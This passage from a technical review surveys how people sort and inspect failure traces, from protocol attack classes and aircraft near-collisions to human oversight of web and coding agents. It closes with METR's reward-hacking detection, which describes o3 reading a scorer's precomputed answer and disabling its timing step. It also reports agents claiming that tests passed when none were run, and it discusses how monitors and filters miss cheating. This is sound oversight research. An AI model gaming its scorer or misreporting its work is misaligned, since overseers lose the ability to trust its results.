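The last reviewer reads 50 traces, as many as the first, but does worse because five traces are only 2.5% of a group of 200, while 50 are 5% of the whole collection. Taking the same number from every group samples large groups less thoroughly than small ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 12, the reviewer would need to read 43 traces from the group of 200.

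One example can be enough, because the reviewer can then ask for more like it. So the value of grouping depends on whether the software separates the 12 from the rest.

### Classes defined by rules

Vick and colleagues built a tool that sorts a model's counterexamples into a few classes. Their eavesdropper model, in which Eve listens while Alice and Bob exchange messages, has infinitely many counterexamples. Each message is plaintext or encrypted, and some are secret. Eve can read any plaintext message. An encrypted message gives Eve the key, so she can read later encrypted messages. The specification requires that Eve never reads a secret message.

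The user supplies *predicates*, which are the comparisons the tool may use to describe a trace. Here there are two: "equals", and "earlier than" for positions in the trace. The tool uses them to write *trace constraints*, each of which states that certain facts hold at certain steps. One constraint defines one class. The tool builds the classes in a loop:

1. A model checker finds a counterexample.
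2. The tool lists every fact about it that the predicates can express, and joins the facts into a trace constraint.
3. It checks that every trace of the model that fits the constraint violates the specification. If some don't, it stops with an error.
4. It removes facts that the violation doesn't need, which makes the class broader.
5. It blocks this class and all earlier ones, then asks the model checker for a counterexample outside them. The loop ends when there are none.

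Finally, it drops any class whose traces all belong to other classes.

Suppose the model checker first finds a trace in which Alice sends an ordinary plaintext message and then a secret plaintext one. The list of facts includes who sent each message and in what order, but the violation needs only one message. After step 4, the constraint is:

There is a step i at which the message is plaintext and secret.

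The next counterexample cannot contain a secret plaintext message. It might be a trace in which Bob sends an encrypted message and Alice then sends an encrypted secret. The tool reduces this to:

Eve has the key at some step i, and the message at a later step j is encrypted and secret.

Every counterexample belongs to at least one of these two classes, so the loop ends. A longer trace can belong to both, for instance if Alice also sends a secret in plaintext later. Such a trace would be a confusing example of either class, so Vick and colleagues prefer classifications in which every class has at least one trace that belongs to no other class.

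Once the loop finishes, a trace of the model is a counterexample if and only if it fits one of the classes. This holds even for traces that nobody has generated, which sampling cannot guarantee. The guarantee requires a formal model and, in practice, a limit on trace length.

The predicates determine whether the loop can finish and how many classes it produces. Vick and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 1 and can rise or fall by 1 at each step, under a specification that it must stay at 1. If the only predicate is "less than 1", the tool cannot describe a trace in which the number only rises, so it stops with an error. With "less than 1" and "greater than 1", it finds two classes. If the user adds "not equal to 1", a single class can cover all the same counterexamples, and both classifications are valid.

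### At least 270,000 attacks in two or three classes

Vick and colleagues applied the tool to the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties set up private communication over an insecure network. They modeled its two variants, which use different kinds of encryption keys, in about 700 lines of code. The specification required that Eve, the attacker, never learn the key that Alice and Bob share. They counted up to 270,000 counterexamples before the program ran out of memory.

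| Variant | Known attack | Classes with "equals" and "earlier than" | Classes after adding a predicate for the known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric-key | Replay: Eve resends a message that someone else sent earlier | 2 | 3 |
| Public-key | Man in the middle: Eve passes messages between Alice and Bob, who think they are talking directly | 2 | 3 |

The number of classes was the same whether the researchers allowed traces of up to 10 steps or up to 100. At 100 steps, the tool took 11 to 15 minutes with the two general predicates and 23 to 33 minutes with the extra one.

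The reduction from hundreds of thousands to two is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the general classes for the symmetric-key variant little more than restates the violation. It contains every trace in which Alice sends a message and Eve later knows the key, but, as Vick and colleagues acknowledge, it does not describe how Eve gets the key.

The replay class describes the attack only because the researchers had supplied a definition of replay. An engineer who had never heard of replay attacks would have received only the two general classes and had to work out the attack from the example traces. The attack went undiscovered for three years after the protocol was published. Vick and colleagues suggest building libraries of such predicates, since their definition of replay doesn't depend on the details of this protocol and could be used for others.

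The replay class is also redundant by their definition, because all its traces lie inside the two general classes. They kept it because it is more specific. A smaller set of classes can therefore be less useful to a reviewer, though they did not test this with engineers.

### Searching for near-collisions

Aircraft encounters have no list of known attacks, so the researchers had to work out the types themselves. An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and issues *advisories*, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for situations in which prototypes of ACAS X failed to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

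In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the surroundings of the system and tries to make it fail. Here it controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an advisory. Its reward had three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of how probable the pilots' actions were, according to a model learned from radar data;
- at the end of a run with a near-collision, a fixed bonus;
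- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the aircraft's closest distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two three-step runs both end in a near-collision. If the steps of the first have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the logarithms add up to −4.6. If the second differs only in its last step, which has a probability of 0.001, the product is 0.0001 and the logarithms add up to −9.2, so the program ranks the first run higher.

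Ordinary falsification looks for the worst violation, which may be one that no system could avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of a crash caused by an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. Searching for the most likely violation instead should waste less of a reviewer's time.

Searches found near-collisions in 18 of 100 runs with two aircraft and 25 of 100 runs with three. Plain random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

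They then sorted the two-aircraft cases by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. In others, an aircraft was turning or changing altitude unusually fast, a pilot at first did the opposite of what the advisory said, or an aircraft suddenly accelerated toward the other. Few cases had a single cause. One encounter could reasonably go in more than one group, because the timing of the crossing mattered, but so did the aircraft turning toward each other and one of them having changed altitude twice beforehand.

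Sorting let the researchers judge whole types at once. They considered sudden accelerations extremely unlikely in practice, partly because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots get. ACAS X could intervene earlier in such cases, but then it would also issue more unnecessary alerts. These traces violate the specification, yet changing the system to prevent them might not be worthwhile.

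One of the three-aircraft types was more serious. All three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend, and all ended up flying at the same vertical rate. When Lee and colleagues showed this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that the team already knew about the problem and was addressing it.

The researchers also searched for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Of 27,000 runs from 2,700 starting positions, 28 contained such a near-collision. These 28 runs came from only ten starting positions, so even a small set of failures can contain several variations on the same encounter.

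### Letting a decision tree do the sorting

Hand-sorting 18 cases is manageable, but Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, had 863 near-collisions among 10,000 simulated encounters. Each encounter had 38 attributes, such as altitude, pilot commands and current advisory, recorded once a second for 50 seconds. The researchers sorted them with a decision tree, which puts a series of yes-or-no questions to each encounter. Usually the questions are simple thresholds, such as "is the airspeed below 200?" Here they were temporal-logic formulas, for example:

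F (advisory active ∧ pilot responding)

The software can translate this formula into English as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding". The people who set up the analysis decide which attributes and operators the formulas may contain.

At each split, the software searches for a short formula that separates near-collisions from safe encounters. It measures separation by *Gini impurity*. If a share f of the encounters in a branch are near-collisions, the branch scores 2f(1 − f), and the software adds the scores of the two branches. The sum is 0 if the formula sends all near-collisions one way and all safe encounters the other, and 1 if both branches are evenly mixed. The software then adds a penalty for the formula's size and keeps the formula with the lowest total.

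Lee and colleagues cut off each recording five seconds before the closest approach. Otherwise, the tree would have sorted the recordings by whether the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is the definition of a near-collision.

They allowed up to four questions in a row, so the tree could have at most 16 end points. Each end point is a category, and the answers that lead to it are its description. Six categories consisted mainly of near-collisions. The paper describes three of them:

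| Category | What happens | Assessment by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft stay apart in altitude until one suddenly accelerates toward the other | Probably no reasonable system could prevent it, and it is extremely rare outside simulation |
| 5 | The aircraft cross in altitude early on, then turn back toward each other | The system had held back an advisory to avoid an unnecessary alert |
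| 6 | The aircraft cross in altitude before a pilot has reacted to an advisory, so following it brings them closer | Choosing an advisory is difficult when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude |

Category 1 contained only two encounters, so the tree can isolate a rare type. Categories 1 and 6 resemble two groups that Lee and colleagues made by hand. The resemblance is weak evidence that the tree sorts as an expert would, because several of the same researchers worked on both projects, and they did not have experts sort the same encounters independently.

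The tree also misplaced some near-collisions. Over 20 trials, the chosen version put an average of 89% of near-collisions in categories made up mainly of near-collisions. The rest, about 97 of the 863, went into categories made up mainly of safe encounters, where a reviewer looking only at near-collision categories would miss them. The simulator had already identified them as near-collisions, so a tool could easily list them separately. Reviewers could use that list to look for types that the tree had failed to describe.

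To check the method, Lee and colleagues ran it on recordings of people signing eight words in Australian Sign Language while wearing sensor gloves. The tree identified the word correctly in 96.3% of new recordings, and its questions matched what the researchers saw in videos of the signs. For example, it separated "same" and "different" from the other words by a bent left little finger. But the software had learned from recordings labeled with the right word, while the aircraft encounters were labeled only as near-collisions or not. For the aircraft, it therefore looked for differences between near-collisions and safe encounters, so it can group together two types of near-collision that differ from safe encounters in the same way.

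*World2Rules* (2026) comes somewhat closer to comparing its results with experts' categories. Its software learned 15 rules from 300 reports of aviation violations, such as "one aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing". According to the paper, the rules correspond to recognized categories of runway incursion. That is encouraging, but the software and experts could agree on the names of categories and still sort individual reports differently.

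AdaStress, an open-source package from NASA, now includes both the search and the sorting. Kundu and colleagues instead use decision trees to guide a falsifier toward more counterexamples.

### Grouping by numerical distance

Many tools group traces by numerical similarity instead of by rules. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each trace into a few numbers that preserve as much of the variation between traces as possible. It then uses k-means to divide the traces into a chosen number of groups, k, putting each trace in the group whose average is nearest. The paper counts each group as a distinct type of failure.

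Sorting failures into types can considerably reduce how much a reviewer has to read. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing self-driving software, condensed roughly 200 distinct failures of each system into about 12 patterns. Manual inspection confirmed that the failures were valid and came from unsafe driving by the system under test. This does not show that each pattern contained only one kind of failure.

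The number of groups, k, is partly a choice, so a count of "types" found this way means little by itself. *DreamTest* therefore compares search methods at every k from 2 to 40. This compares the methods fairly, but a reviewer still has to choose one value.

The units matter too. In three ten-step runs of the docking robot, for example, the log records the robot's position and whether the vase is broken (1) or intact (0).

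- Run P is a clean run.
- Run Q follows the same path, but the vase is broken for the last five steps.
- Run R breaks nothing, but is 10 cm to the side of P at every step.

The usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Between P and Q it is √5, or about 2.2. If the log records positions in centimeters, the distance between P and R is √(10 × 10²), or about 32, so the software would treat the run with the broken vase as nearly identical to the clean one. If the log uses meters, the distance between P and R is only √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.3, and Q becomes the outlier. Tools often rescale their data to keep the choice of units from affecting the result, but someone still has to decide how much a broken vase should count compared with a small detour.

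PCA may make rare behavior even harder to find because it keeps the directions in which traces vary most. If 12 runs in 1,000 break the vase, the variance of "broken" at the end of the run is 0.012 × 0.988, or about 0.012, compared with 0.25 for a feature that splits the runs evenly. PCA is therefore likely to discard the rare feature unless someone has given it extra weight.

### Showing the most different trace next

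Software engineers have a similar problem with *fuzzers*, programs that generate random inputs to make other software fail. A fuzzer can produce thousands of failing tests overnight, and some bugs cause thousands of times more failures than others. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) proposed ranking the tests instead of grouping them. Its method, *furthest point first*, repeatedly adds the test that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already listed.

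Suppose five tests lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 50. The list starts with 0, and each new test is the one furthest from its nearest listed neighbor. The second test is therefore 50. The third is 10, which is 10 away from 0, while 1 and 2 are closer to it. The last two are 2 and 1. Because the near copies of the first test come last, a reviewer who stops after three tests has seen all three kinds, and nobody had to choose a number of groups.

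Chen and colleagues tested this on old versions of GCC, which compiles C code, and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. They knew which bug caused each failure because they had traced failures to later repairs and classified the rest by hand. Few other studies of sorting have this information.

| Failures | Tests after removing duplicates | Distinct bugs | Speed-up in reaching every bug, compared with random order |
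|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 704 | 11 | 32 times |
| GCC producing wrong code | 1,275 | 35 | 2.6 times |
| SpiderMonkey | 1,749 | 28 | 4.6 times |

A developer who read 15 SpiderMonkey tests in random order could expect to see five bugs. The first 15 in the ranking covered 11.

Chen and colleagues had first tried clustering, which did worse than ranking. On the wrong-code failures, even the best clustering missed 15 or more of the 35 bugs. They attribute this to fuzzing finding many bugs that only one or a few tests trigger, because clustering tends to absorb those tests into larger groups. Ranking makes no assumption about group size. Unwanted traces may well follow the same pattern, with a few common types and many rare ones.

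For these figures, the researchers counted a bug as found as soon as the list included a test that triggered it, which assumes that a developer who sees that test will always recognize the bug.

Ranking also depended on shortening the tests first. Software had cut the typical SpiderMonkey test from over 100 kilobytes to 68 bytes by removing whatever wasn't needed to trigger the failure. Without this step, many rankings were worse than random order, because irrelevant differences outweighed the relevant ones. Long recordings of an agent would probably cause the same problem. Shortening can also change which bug a test triggers, as it did for 23% of the SpiderMonkey tests.

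Developers can also mark tests that show bugs they already know about, and the ranking then moves similar tests down the list. This worked reasonably well for SpiderMonkey. It would save time for someone reviewing traces, but it would also move down an unwanted trace that closely resembled a dismissed one.

### Features that nobody chose

In all four methods, people decide which differences the software can take into account:

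| Method | What people choose | What happens to a behavior that the choices don't capture |
|---|---|---|
| Trace constraints | Predicates | The tool stops if it cannot describe a violation, but ignores anything else |
| Decision tree | Attributes, operators and the definition of failure | It is mixed in with other traces that give the same answers |
| Clustering | Attributes, their scale and usually the number of groups | It joins the nearest group |
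| Furthest point first | Measure of distance | It ranks low if it otherwise resembles a trace already listed |

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good choice of measure. Chen and colleagues wrote a detector for 45 features of C programs that they guessed might be linked to compiler bugs, and found no evidence that it helped with the wrong-code failures. The best measure for those was a record of which compiler functions had run. For the crashes and the SpiderMonkey failures, the best measure combined the similarity of the tests' text with that of the error output. They tried many measures because they didn't know in advance which would work. They could compare them only because they already knew which bug caused each failure, information that a reviewer looking for unforeseen behavior doesn't have.

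Recording the right feature isn't always enough either. Suppose the docking robot passes too close to a person in 200 runs and also breaks the vase in 12 of them. Even if the log includes the vase and the predicates can refer to it, the tool by Vick and colleagues will remove it from the trace constraint, because the violation can occur without it. The decision tree will split on the vase only if a broken vase helps predict that the robot comes too close to someone. Both methods organize traces around the failure people have already defined, so the 12 runs stay in the group of 200. If the robot breaks the vase but keeps its distance from people, the constraints don't cover the run, and the tree classifies it as safe.

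Clustering and ranking don't need a definition of failure, so engineers can apply them to all recorded traces, including those that satisfy the specification. This makes the methods more likely to expose a behavior nobody foresaw, provided the log records it and the distance measure gives it enough weight. Reviewers can improve their chances by ranking the traces within each large group and reading the first few, instead of relying on one typical example. The trace nearest the center of a group is a particularly poor guide to rare behavior. A reviewer who reads only that trace, finds that the robot merely passed someone behind a glass partition, and dismisses all 200 traces will miss the 12 in which the robot broke a vase.

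## Checking the step-by-step record of a web-browsing agent

Even when software sorts traces well, a person still has to read the ones it selects. A web-browsing agent's trace can mix page visits, clicks, typed searches, screenshots and the agent's commentary. The user's request is often only a sentence or two of English, so the reviewer has to infer much of what the user wanted.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's traces, with 12 participants in each. All worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that displays the agent's plan, a text entry for every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any point,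 and the agent needs their approval for irreversible actions.

### Errors left in three everyday tasks

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might in ordinary use. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three added items, but the agent had added only two |
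| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a youth ticket price that it couldn't find |

Overall, 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. These figures describe the person and the agent together, so they include errors that people noticed but failed to fix. For example, in six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. The family planned four visits, so an error of $5 in one ticket price would change the savings by $20. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

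Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price looked as plausible as a real one, so they had no reason to check the trace. The participant with the incomplete cart read the log and believed it.

The agent was also slow, and most participants wanted to do something else while it worked, which made it easy to miss its decisions. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but did not look into them. One of them saw that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

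### What counted as correct changed along the way

Some participants changed their idea of a correct result as they watched the agent work. Seven revised their goals after seeing partial or complete results. Five added dishes once they had seen the menu, and three, two of whom had also added dishes, changed the output format they wanted. The seventh asked for a table comparing several vendors instead when the restaurant's website had technical problems. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

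People also disagreed about what the original request meant. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to use a different one: the average, the highest, or the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored results against each person's revised goal and treated the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so they would have counted more errors under a stricter rule.

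The user's request didn't say whether the family lived in Washington, and the agent's default assumption depended on how each website worked. It consistently assumed that they did for a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, and that they didn't for the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency.

This makes it harder to say what a reviewer has missed. In the capture-the-flag experiments, the intent was fixed before anyone saw a trace, but here seeing the trace helped people decide what they wanted. A result that was acceptable when the agent started could therefore be unwanted by the time it finished. A more detailed request would settle some of these questions in advance, but it can't cover choices the person doesn't yet know about.

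### Flowchart, citations or checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- *Citation* explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. (This was a checklist in plain English, not a formal specification.)

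Participants judged whether the agent's answers to nine questions were correct. They used each display for three answers, two of which were wrong. The full trace was always available alongside the display. Participants could also reply that there was too little information, which counted as correct for some questions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time (minutes) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
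|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 | 2.08 |

Participants liked the original Magentic-UI display least, with a mean rank of 3.00. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original came first because of its detail. Almost every display was ranked first by at least one participant and last by another.

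The ranking by errors found is only suggestive. Each display had its own questions, so the Specification questions may have been easier. Even if the questions were equally hard and the verdicts were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference between Specification and Flowchart would be about −2 to +54 points. People also spent the most time with Specification, which may have helped them find more errors.

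### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

The results suggest a trade-off between detail and summary. A full list of steps contains the evidence of an error, but most of the steps are irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 recordings of web agents by hand and found that the average recording had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to check the answer. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

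Summaries can omit or misstate what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and on average a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its session. A short report has to leave most actions out, but some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

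An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a summary can hide an error. A user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The summary lists four sensible steps: the agent searches for apartments, applies the student filter, sorts by price and returns the first result. But the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city, and a reviewer can see this only by looking at the location it entered.

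In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Four cited the mere presence of evidence. One of these four said the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Checking this way offers little protection against errors on criteria the reviewer hasn't thought of, which was also the problem with the robot and the vase.

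Looking at the process did help when a step was missing. In a task to find reviews by people with children, one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. An outline of the process can therefore reveal a bad plan, but it is much less likely to reveal mistakes in carrying out a good one. That may be why people found the fewest errors with Flowchart, the display most focused on process.

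Leaving out the process also caused difficulties. Participants using Specification turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation, and some couldn't see how the separate requirements fitted together. The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick.

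### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Marks showed which requirements the agent had met, which it had contradicted, and which it had found no information about. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a web browser to check it.

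The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples. The researchers treated 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
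| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy arose because participants rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24 (54%).

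The change in confidence also removed a useful warning sign. With the original display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new display, they were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because they stood out even when they were wrong.

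With 12 participants, these estimates are very imprecise. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the display makes no difference. The interval for time spent catching errors also includes zero. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and only barely. It is based on just 11 missed errors per display, some of them by the same people. It is also one of nine intervals the researchers calculated, and if the display had no effect at all and the nine were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one excluded zero.

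Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL, a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters. Fourteen users each checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary list of source links. Both versions included the full trace. With HANSEL, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, and people reached correct answers in 130 seconds instead of 168. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times out of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Some users checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

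*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in a larger study of a coding agent. The 36 participants each completed six programming tasks. In two of these, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

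The answers were more informative when Dissanayake and colleagues asked people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The average rating was 4.14 for defects they had fixed and 3.49 for those they hadn't. Sixteen participants fixed one defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing people. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

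### Finding information in a long trace

Better displays can help people who know what they are looking for. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, commands, files and timings in separate views. Eight participants examined recordings of an agent training an image classifier or improving the instructions for a medical question-answering system. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each recording, such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. Each person used AgentGUI for one recording and an existing dashboard for the other.

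| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant, although a single score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. Participants also found AgentGUI less frustrating and mentally demanding.

Each of these questions told participants what to find, and the quiz also told them where to look. A reviewer checking for unintended behavior has no such guidance and may not know whether there is anything to find. If the agent had secretly altered the program that scored its classifier, for example, a participant could still have correctly reported the training time, the output files and the final score without wondering whether the score was genuine.

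So the 93% measures how well people retrieve information, not how often they catch unwanted actions. To measure that, researchers would have to include unwanted actions in some recordings, ask reviewers for a verdict without pointing to those actions, and count how many the reviewers flagged. They would also need recordings without unwanted actions to measure false alarms. AgentGUI might well do better than the dashboard in such a test, but, as with ASQ-IT, faster searching mainly helps reviewers who already suspect something.

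### Supervising the agent before and during a run

A reviewer who reads a finished trace may be too late to stop a purchase or a message to a customer. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that oversight also included setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, and monitoring it as it worked.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than how well they corrected the ones they could see. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies,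 but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

Preventing problematic actions can be worthwhile even if people get no better at catching them. Suppose an agent would take 40 problematic actions over 100 tasks and its supervisor stops half of them, so 20 get through. If agreeing on a plan first reduces the 40 to 20, and the supervisor again stops half, only 10 get through. The catch rate is 50% both times, so measuring only the catch rate would not show the benefit.

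A plan can't prevent every problem, because some choices come up only during the run, as with the missing ticket price. Participants' accounts in the comparison of strategies suggest that people had to recognize, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed, and that being able to intervene wasn't enough by itself.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes making such moments easier to see by grouping actions under goals and sub-goals instead of listing them in order, and by presenting updates as points where the user can intervene. It also recommends screenshots or short video replays as evidence. Grouping would shorten the list, but it could hide errors in the same way as the flowchart. A heading such as "search for apartments in Detroit" would look fine even if the agent had typed the wrong city, so the display would also have to show the location the agent entered.

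## Searching agent transcripts for reward hacking

The participants in the web-agent studies each checked a handful of results. An organization that tests new AI models may collect thousands of transcripts, far more than people can read closely, and only a few of them may contain cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dealt with this problem. METR gives models tasks in software development and AI research and scores the results with software. A model can sometimes get a high score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the task.

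In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. The scorer checked only whether the result was correct and fast, so this unwanted trace satisfied the specification very well.

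### How METR chose what people should read

METR used two filters, each suited to a different collection of tasks.

- *Score filter.* On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs.
- *Monitor.* On HCAST, another set of tasks, many runs simply pass or fail, so a top score is nothing unusual. Here METR had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected cheating.

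Both filters raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to pick a small set of runs for people to read. For three groups of RE-Bench tasks where the score filter had found cheating, staff then read every run. They found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score.

With these methods, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. A reviewer's workload therefore depends heavily on the task. A random sample of 100 HCAST runs would probably contain one case or none.

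METR found that people reviewing flagged runs can easily recognize reward hacking when the model describes its strategy, but otherwise they may need to know the task well and read the code carefully. METR also expects that it might one day lose confidence in this manual review.

### Estimating the cases that both filters missed

METR compared the two filters on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). People confirmed five cases of reward hacking:

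| | Score filter found it | Score filter missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor found it | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor missed it | 1 | unknown |

The overlap between the two filters can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch carry marks from the first. The monitor found four cases, and the score filter found three, two of which the monitor had also found. If the monitor finds two-thirds of all cases, the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Five are known, so by this estimate both filters missed one.

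METR did not make this calculation, and the counts are too small to support it. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared cases, each filter would have found three, with an overlap of one, and the estimate would be 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If the monitor had instead caught the one case that only the other filter found, the estimate would be 5 × 3 / 3 = 5, which would mean the two filters had found every case.

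The calculation also assumes that the filters work independently, meaning that the second filter is equally likely to find a case whether or not the first found it. That is doubtful here, because both filters easily find a successful hack that the model openly describes, and both struggle with a failed attempt that the model never mentions. In a failed attempt, the score stays ordinary and the monitor has to infer the intention from the code. If the runs contained ten such attempts and neither filter found any, the estimate would still be 6, although the true total would be at least 15. If each filter instead specialized in cases that the other tends to miss, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high.

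People also had to confirm every case, whichever filter had selected it. Any hack they did not recognize would be missing from both counts, so the estimate covers only the kinds of hack they can recognize. METR concluded from the mismatch between the filters that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

A more direct check is to read a random sample of the runs that no filter selected. METR came close to this in a pilot with OpenAI, which ran a METR classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI returned the 15 with the highest suspicion scores and ten chosen at random from the rest. Reading the 15 flagged queries confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. But a random sample of ten is too small to show that reward hacking is rare in the rest. Even if all ten were clean, as many as 26% of the remaining queries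 could still contain it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean cases.

### Deciding what counts as cheating

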